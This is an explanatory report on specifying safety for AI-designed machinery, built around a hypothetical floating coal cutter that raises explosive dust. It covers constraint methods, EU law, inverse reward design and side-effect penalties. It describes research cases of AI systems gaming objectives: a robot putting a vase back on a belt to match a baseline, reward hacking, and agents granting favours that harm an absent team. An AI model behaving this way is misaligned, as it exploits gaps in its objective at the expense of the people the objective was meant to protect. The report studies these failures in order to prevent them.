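Choosing the cheapest design within a hard limit can also miss a much safer design that costs slightly more. Suppose a design C costs 129 and has a chance of exactly 1 in 10,000. The hard limit selects C because it is cheaper than B, although B is ten times safer and costs only one unit more. A penalty alone doesn't solve this. With a weight of 20,000, A has the lowest score at 120, compared with 130.2 for B and 131 for C. If the specification has both the limit and the penalty, the limit removes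 A and the penalty then favours B over C.

This combination is close to a test that Gleirscher and Kugele report from British and Australian regulation, under which a system counts as safe once any further reduction in risk would cost grossly more than it is worth. Moving from C to B costs €1,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a fatal accident by 0.00009, which is about €11 million for each accident prevented. If the company values preventing a death at €10 million, the cost is slightly more than the benefit but not grossly more, so the company should choose B. With a plain weight of 10,000, C would still be selected, because its total is 130 and B's is 130.1. Doubling the weight is a simple way to add the bias towards safety that the test requires.

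Engineers can show the trade-off between cost and safety by running the search at several limits. Here the cheapest design costs 100 with a limit of 1 in 1,000, 129 with 1 in 10,000 and 130 with 1 in 100,000. Anyone who saw these costs together would probably choose the strictest limit, since it adds only 1 to the cost of meeting the 1 in 10,000 limit.

### Enforcing constraints in generative models

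Engineers can make a generative model obey constraints by changing how they train it or by steering it as it generates a design.

Regenwetter and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks to avoid invalid designs. In these models, one network generates designs and a second learns to distinguish them from real, valid ones. The first improves by producing designs that the second misclassifies as real. An existing method also trains the second network on invalid designs, labelled as fake. The new method instead trains it to distinguish valid, invalid and fake designs as three separate classes. It also rewards variety, because a model that avoids invalid designs can end up repeating a few valid ones.

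These are the average shares of new designs that broke a constraint in five of the tasks:

| Task | Valid examples only | Invalid treated as fake | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car chassis | 4.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.8% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Heat exchanger | 5.4% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Cantilever beam | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Ship hull | 94.0% | 93.5% | 92.1% |

The gains varied by type of design. For car chassis, the older method produced designs that broke the fewest limits but were less varied than those from ordinary training. The three-group method produced the most varied chassis, but its rise for bicycle frames was no larger than random variation. More than nine in ten ship hulls were still invalid with either method.

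In the strongest result, which comes from a simplified test problem, a model trained on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid examples broke the constraint 2.0% of the time, compared with 11.9% for a model trained on 16,000 valid examples. Invalid examples contain information that additional valid ones don't.

The choice of invalid examples also matters. In a topology optimisation task, 32.8% of the structures from an ordinary model had disconnected pieces. The three-group method cut the rate to 17.6% when the researchers made invalid examples by adding specks of loose material to good structures. The rate fell to 14.8% when they used the ordinary model's own failures instead, probably because those were closer to valid designs.

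A company can also generate many designs and throw away any that a trained classifier rejects. Regenwetter and colleagues found that this left even fewer invalid designs than their best training method, but it can be slow. They estimate that an ordinary model would take about 33 times as long to produce one acceptable ship hull as a model trained on invalid examples.

All of these methods need somebody to label designs as valid or invalid. If nobody checks for dust, the floating machine is labeled valid and the model learns to make more designs like it.

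*Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) instead steers a model that someone else has already trained. The method works with diffusion models and similar systems, which start from random noise and refine it over many small steps. It expresses the constraint as a barrier function b(x), which is zero or positive when the result x is acceptable. For the dust limit, b(x) would be 9 minus the dust concentration.

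The method starts from random noise, which almost never satisfies a constraint, so it lets the design exceed the limit by an allowance that shrinks steadily to zero. If the limit is 9 g/m³ and the noise corresponds to a machine that raises 49 g/m³, the allowance starts at 40. Halfway through, it is 20, so the design may raise at most 29 g/m³. At the end, the allowance is zero and the design may raise at most 9 g/m³.

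At each step, the program checks where the model is about to move. If that move respects the current limit with enough to spare, the program leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction that will do. Writing B for the barrier plus the allowance, the condition is

B(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt) × B(now),

where Δt is the length of a step and α controls how quickly B may fall. B is zero or positive at the start. As long as αΔt is no greater than 1, the condition keeps B zero or positive at every later step. The allowance has disappeared by the end, so b(x) itself must be zero or positive, and the result meets the constraint.

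Most of the correction happens early, when the sample is still mostly noise. The researchers compared their method with one that forces the sample back inside the limits at every step. When the task was to generate a bedroom with a dark lower third, the forcing method produced what looked like a strip of black tape, while the researchers' method produced a plausible room.

Gadginmath and colleagues report that every result in their experiments met its constraint. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to push a block into place without jerky movements. Over 100 attempts, the original model broke the smoothness limit an average of 14 times per attempt, and the steered model never did. Both did the task equally well, but steering increased the time to produce each plan from 47 to 63 milliseconds. The other experiments used images and a simulated physical system, so it is still unknown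 whether the method works on machine designs.

The program also departs slightly from the proof by replacing the exact condition with a straight-line approximation, whose error shrinks as the steps get shorter. Gadginmath and colleagues didn't prove a bound on the total error, although they saw no violations in practice. The guarantee didn't hold for a model that works on compressed images, because decompression distorted the result.

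In machine design, evaluating b can require a long simulation, and the program has to evaluate b, and how b changes with the design, at every step. With 200 steps and a two-hour simulation, a single design would take almost 17 days. Engineers would have to replace the simulation with a trained predictor, which can be wrong. When Gadginmath and colleagues used trained image classifiers as the barrier, the classifiers sometimes rated unsafe images as safe, so the program did not correct them.

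The proof guarantees only that b(x) is zero or positive, so the intended safety property can still fail. For example, if b measures dust at the operator's seat, the method will reliably produce machines that blow the dust somewhere else. The paper rightly advises engineers to use the method to enforce a stated constraint, "not as a substitute for specifying what safety means".

### Legal duties and responsibility

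The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies in October 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly and EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace safety. The Regulation covers most machines with moving parts and a motor, including machines that cut coal, but excludes mine winding gear (the hoists in mine shafts).

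The manufacturer must carry out a risk assessment or have one done, and must then design and build the machine to take account of the results. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that this duty applies even before official technical standards exist for that kind of machine. A company developing an air-cushion coal cutter, for example, can't put off the risk assessment until there is a standard for such machines.

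The Regulation defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person who makes a machine, or has it designed or made, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A person who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use is also a manufacturer. Software is not a person in law, so if an AI system designs the floating machine, the manufacturer is the company that sells the machine under its own name, just as if it had hired an outside design office. A mining company that builds the machine for its own mine is a manufacturer too. A firm that only supplies the design software doesn't fit either description.

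The rules are less clear-cut for changes to an existing machine. Under the Regulation, whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If a mine used an optimiser to redesign the skirt of a machine it had bought, the new skirt could raise far more dust without counting as a substantial modification.

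The Regulation requires a stricter approval procedure for the most dangerous categories of machine. The European Commission decides which categories to add partly from records of past accidents, which a new type of machine doesn't have. But it can also add a category that presents a serious risk if existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for that kind of technology.

In 2026, the European Union changed its rules so that most of the AI Act's detailed requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These concern high-risk AI inside a machine, such as a vision system that stops the machine when a person comes near. The change adds no duties for the manufacturer of a coal cutter that was designed by an AI system but has no AI on board.

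A separate law, Directive 2014/34/EU, covers equipment for explosive atmospheres, including mines with methane or combustible dust. It sorts mining equipment into two categories. M1 equipment must keep working safely in an explosive atmosphere, even with two independent faults. M2 equipment must switch off when such an atmosphere forms. Neither category suits the floating machine, because it raises more dust if it keeps running and skids across the rock if it stops.

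The Directive also requires manufacturers to prevent, if possible, explosive atmospheres that the equipment itself may produce or release, before trying to prevent ignition. A careful engineer would read this as a ban on blowing floor dust into the air, but a manufacturer could argue that the machine didn't produce or release the dust because it was already there. The specification should avoid this dispute by setting an explicit dust limit.

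After an accident, the company's liability depends partly on what it could have known. Taylor Wessing advises manufacturers to take account of both current technical standards and the state of science and technology to avoid liability. EU product liability law generally allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on sale. That defence would be very weak for a machine that blows coal dust around a mine, even if the design software's output never mentioned coal dust explosions, because researchers have published on them for decades.

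## Designing safely when the specification is known to be incomplete

A company can follow all of this advice and still leave a hazard out of the specification because nobody thought of it. Researchers disagree about how much a longer specification would help.

### The dispute over long specifications

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 and 2022 that AI safety researchers were wrong to ignore the practices of other engineers. He wanted hundreds of pages setting out how a system should behave in each area of use and how much error was acceptable.

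Steven Byrnes argues that nobody could write a specification for an AI agent that founds and runs an innovative company. When he was a physicist at an engineering firm, his colleagues built a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could specify the sensor because they knew it had to deliver a measurement every so many milliseconds, with limited noise, under known conditions. A bridge can be specified in the same way. But when Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet.

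Byrnes doesn't think a list of prohibitions would help such an agent either. It will find loopholes if it obeys only the letter of the list, and if it obeys the spirit, "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions. He still considers ordinary engineering practice the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, and he criticises AI companies for racing ahead without it.

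An AI-designed coal cutter is much closer to the bridge than to the agent. The company knows what the machine is for and roughly where it will work, but it can't list all the possible designs beforehand. Twenty yes-or-no choices, such as whether the machine floats, allow more than a million combinations, each with its own hazards. Engineers can limit some harms without knowing the design, as they do with the dust limit, but only harms they have thought of.

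Once the system has proposed a machine, engineers can analyse it like any other, so Achiam's advice suits the finished proposal. Byrnes's doubts apply to the search that produces it. A company can make the search easier to specify by asking for one subsystem at a time, but then it will miss improvements that require changing the whole machine.

### Treating the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a method for objectives that leave something out. The system assumes that the designer chose an objective that worked well in the setting they had in mind. It then works out which true objectives could have led to that choice:

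P(stated | true) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of what the system would do in that setting if it followed the stated objective. A larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true objective.

Suppose the engineers had two older coal cutters in mind. One has dry cutting heads and costs €50 per tonne of coal, and the other has wet heads and costs €52. Neither blows air at the floor. The engineers ask only for low cost, which selects the dry machine. They would have got the same machine if they had also asked for little air movement at the floor, so their request gives no evidence about whether air movement matters. If the system starts with a 50% probability that it does, the probability stays at 50%.

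Now the search finds the floating machine at €48. If air movement doesn't matter, it is €2 cheaper than the dry machine. If each metre per second of air speed costs €0.10 per tonne, the jets at 128 m/s raise its true cost to €60.80. A cautious system compares the worst plausible cost of each machine, €60.80 against €50, and keeps the dry machine.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The designer's map had only dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took its objective literally could drive through the lava, while the cautious robot tended to avoid it, even with no label for lava and only 50 sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot headed for lava that the software misclassified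 as the target. The sorting also made it harder for the cautious robot to work out which true objectives fitted the designer's choice. Similarly, a mining simulator that reports only the average air speed in the roadway could make the floating machine look harmless.

The method also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold. Similarly, a system that reasoned from high-wheeled bicycles might have rejected the chain drive. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this problem.

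*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) raises a more serious objection. Inverse reward design assumes that the stated objective was right for the setting the designer had in mind, so it doesn't help if the objective was wrong even for that setting.

The two older coal cutters show how this could go wrong. Suppose the dry machine raises five units of dust and the wet one raises one, and each unit does €1 of harm per tonne. Counting that harm, the wet machine is better, at €53 against €55. The engineers still ask only for low cost, perhaps because they think of dust as the mine operator's job. With β = 1 and a choice between "low cost" and "low cost and little dust", the formula gives an 88% chance that engineers would ask for low cost alone if dust didn't matter, and a 12% chance if it did. A system that started with even odds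 would end up 88% sure that dust doesn't matter, because the omission counts as evidence that it doesn't.

Later researchers have also planned for several possible objectives. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as assuming the worst case for each state or for a whole course of action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against every objective that is sufficiently correlated with the true one. An objective that counted dust could belong to that set if it ranked most ordinary coal cutters in much the same order as cost does, but the system would still need some measure of dust.

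### Charging for side effects

A side-effect penalty charges the system for changing its surroundings, so nobody has to name each harm. For a system that minimises cost, the score becomes

cost + λ × d(s, b),

where s is the state of the mine with the machine at work, b is a baseline state, d measures the difference between them, and λ is the price of each unit of change. If the simulator includes dust, raising it adds to the charge. If it doesn't, the charge for dust is zero.

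Krakovna and colleagues used small simulated worlds to show how much the baseline matters. The simplest baseline is the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, this baseline led a robot to take a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating the sushi would have changed the world from that state. In a mine, this baseline would penalize the machine for methane that seeps out of the coal whether or not the machine runs.

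Another baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. In one test, the robot's job was to take a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The robot took the vase off, collected its reward and then put it back on the belt to match the baseline, in which the vase broke.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment fixed this in the tests, but doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driver did nothing, so spilling coffee in it wouldn't be penalized. The floating machine has the same problem, since doing nothing while it travels could mean switching off the fan, which makes it skid. Comparing the mine with and without the machine avoids this.

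The choice of d is just as important. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. The system may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Mass would also be a poor measure for the mining machine. If it cuts 500 tonnes of coal and lifts 100 kg of dust in a shift, the coal outweighs the dust by 5,000 to 1.

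Krakovna and colleagues instead base the penalty on how many states of the world become harder to reach, which captures irreversible damage. Breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one. But a dust cloud settles again, so the penalty for it may be very small unless the simulator also models dust explosions.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, penalise changes in the system's ability to achieve other goals:

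penalty = (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Each Qᵢ estimates how well the system could still achieve the i-th of n extra goals. The hope is that a system that stays able to pursue many goals also preserves what people care about. A dust cloud would count if it made some of those goals, such as walking through the roadway, harder to achieve.

Turner and colleagues tested this in a game where patterns of living cells grow and die, and an agent can wreck a pattern just by walking past. Surprisingly, one randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects. Across four tasks, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% as many side effects as an agent trained without the penalty. In the most chaotic task, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward, but in another task it earned less. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

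Suppose the company could also buy coal for €60 a tonne and use no machine. Cutting coal changes the mine a lot, so the rolling machine causes 4 units of change per tonne and the floating one 5. These are the scores for three values of λ:

| λ | No machine | Rolling, €50 | Floating, €48 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 | No machine |
| 2.2 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 59.0 | Rolling |
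| 1.5 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 55.5 | Floating |

The rolling machine wins only if λ is between 2 and 2.5. An engineer who starts at 12 and keeps halving λ goes from 3 to 1.5 and never sees the rolling machine. Lindner and colleagues warn of this jump from a system that does nothing to one that is unsafe. They also note that a penalty on all change discourages beneficial side effects. A method in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) therefore penalises only negative changes, though the result then depends on how well the system can tell which changes are negative.

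*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. With the penalty, harm from the risky favours fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of all favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. More than half of the harm remained even though the researchers had named it in advance. The experiment doesn't test whether a penalty reduces harms that nobody listed.

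### When a question is worth asking

The right question can reveal an omitted constraint, but the system has to choose that question from thousands.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measure the value of a question by the loss that even the safest plan can incur without the answer:

Δ = min over designs of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan. If the same design is best either way, Δ is zero and the question isn't worth asking.

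Suppose the system doesn't know whether there is coal dust on the mine floor. If there is, the floating machine is unacceptable and has a loss of 1. If there isn't, the rolling machine costs €2 a tonne more than necessary, a loss of about 0.04. Rolling is the safer choice, so Δ is about 0.04. Without dust, a mine that produces a million tonnes a year would waste €2 million a year on the rolling machine, which it could avoid with a phone call to check.

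This figure assumes that the system accounts for the possibility that the floor might be dusty. If it doesn't, it returns the floating machine, and the mine risks the full loss. The formula can only rank questions that somebody has already thought of.

The value of a question also depends on what other information the system has. In a door-to-door transport task from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself but changes the best plan once the other missing facts are known. The same is true of methane in the mine. A system with no information about the dust could stop asking questions because 0.9% methane is under the legal limit, even though that much is enough to make the floating machine's dust cloud explosive.

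Tang and colleagues tested four language models on 43 planning tasks, such as routes and staff rotas. The records lacked some facts, which the models could get by querying a simulated operator modelled on how 19 people had answered such questions. When the models were given every fact, 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable, depending on the model. This rose to 58–98% when they had to query the operator for the missing facts.

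The models were also poor at choosing questions. Three of them learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. The fourth hardly asked anything. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

The operator answered only questions about specific things, so the models learned nothing by asking "Are there any other constraints?" A mining engineer would probably give a more helpful answer, but real people also leave things out. When the human participants received a wrong plan, 43% of their replies didn't include the fact needed to correct it.

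Asking questions works better when the unknowns are few and already identified. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a program found a nearly optimal course of action after fewer than 50 questions, which was fewer than one per unknown number in the objective. It took more questions to prove that the course of action was nearly optimal.

Lindner and colleagues suggest combining questions with side-effect penalties. If a design would cause a large change, the system would consult the designer instead of lowering the design's score. For the floating machine, the system could ask, "This design blows air across the floor at 128 m/s. Is that acceptable?" An engineer who had forgotten about dust would have a good chance of remembering it.

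### Review triggered by novelty

A company can apply the same idea to whole designs by requiring a fresh hazard analysis whenever a design is too far from machines it already understands. For each feature, engineers can measure the distance as

z = |new value − average of earlier machines| ÷ their typical spread

and call for a review if any z exceeds, say, 3. If the air near the floor moved at about 1 m/s around earlier coal cutters, give or take 0.3 m/s, the floating machine has a z of more than 400.

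Whether the machine gets reviewed depends on which features are on the list. Its mass, size, speed and power might all look ordinary for a coal cutter. If nobody listed air speed near the floor, it would pass without review. Engineers can reduce this risk with broader triggers for review, such as any new way of moving, any new material and any part that earlier machines had but this one lacks. The last would have flagged the missing interlocks on the Therac-25.

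Small changes can also add up. In the earlier example, changing the clamp's handle by up to 5 mm was safe. Three 4 mm updates would each pass, but together they could shrink the gap for fingers from 35 mm to 11 mm. Engineers should therefore measure the total change from the last design they reviewed in full, even if they have built several others since.

Reviews make new designs more expensive. If a review costs €200,000 and a new machine would save €150,000, the company will keep the old one, with its hazards. A rule requiring such reviews could have delayed the safety bicycle while high-wheelers went on throwing riders over the handlebars. A graded rule would cost less. A new material might need a day's work checking for sparks and corrosion, while a new way of moving would need a full hazard analysis. The reviewers should also compare the new machine's hazards with those of the machine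 it would replace.

Marklund and colleagues describe a stricter approach that AI developers already use, which is to keep a model close to an earlier version during later training or to stop that training early. Both methods reduce risk but also limit how much value the system can produce. A review takes time, but a new design that turns out to be safe can still pass it.

Reviewers may stop paying attention if nearly every design they see is sound. A participant in an online discussion about AI-designed fusion plants suggested adding obviously sabotaged designs to the queue, much as airport screeners sometimes see a digital image of a gun in a bag. This would show whether reviewers were paying attention, although an obvious fault is much easier to spot than a missing constraint.

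### Trial and error

Some people expect fast redesign to solve most of the problem. A commenter on a story about AI-run industry argued that a car designed by AI was more likely to lack a structure that no crash test required than to contain anything sinister. Human designers make the same mistake, but with an automated system, engineers could add the missing requirement to the objective and have a new design ready for prototyping the same week.

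Marklund and colleagues agree that people can usually fix a known failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. In reply to the commenter, the story's author also worried that reports on outcomes may not reveal risks that build up across a whole system, and that efforts to reduce near misses could turn them into catastrophes.

Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that trial and error works only if people notice a problem and can still correct it in a later round. It fails for harms that stay hidden, appear too late or can't be undone, as in his fusion generator scenario.

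Byrnes accepts trial and error when engineers can run unlimited, low-stakes tests of the exact thing they care about, but he doubts it when the tests differ from real use. If a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the yield, then one with two tenths, gives no assurance about the full-sized weapon. Dust explosions also have a threshold, so in air without methane, clouds of 10, 30 and 50 g/m³ may all fail to explode, and one at 70 g/m³ may still explode.

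The mining machine has hazards of both kinds:

| Hazard | When people would find out | Does trial and error work? |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding down slopes | On the first slope | Yes, if nobody is in the way |
| Skidding when the power fails | In the first power-cut test | Yes, if nobody is on board |
| Dust at the operator's seat | On the first dusty floor | Yes, but the fix may only move the dust |
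| Overheating fan bearing | After hours or months | Only if someone monitors its temperature |
| Recirculated methane | When gas builds up at a monitor | Only if monitors are in the right places |
| Lung disease | After years | No |
| Coal dust settling on top of rock dust | Perhaps only after an explosion | No |
| Explosion of dust and gas | When the mixture meets a spark | No |

Fast redesign does little for the last three. If lung disease takes ten years to appear and the company changes the design every week, it will have gone through about 520 designs before the first diagnosis. Nobody could easily tell which of them caused the disease.

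Explosions are hard to catch in a trial because they need a spark at the wrong moment. If one happens every 1,000 shifts on average, a trial of 30 shifts would pass without an explosion 97% of the time. If the company then ran 50 machines for two shifts a day, it could expect an explosion about every ten days.

Engineers can move some of these hazards into the first group by measuring the cause instead of waiting for the harm. A dust meter can measure within minutes the dust that would take years to visibly harm a miner's lungs, and engineers can test with limestone dust, which can't explode. They can then fix the design and test it again the next week, as the commenter hoped. But somebody has to think of measuring dust. Against slow or deadly hazards that nobody has thought of, the company can take only general precautions, such as running a few machines for a long time, with few people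 nearby, before building more.
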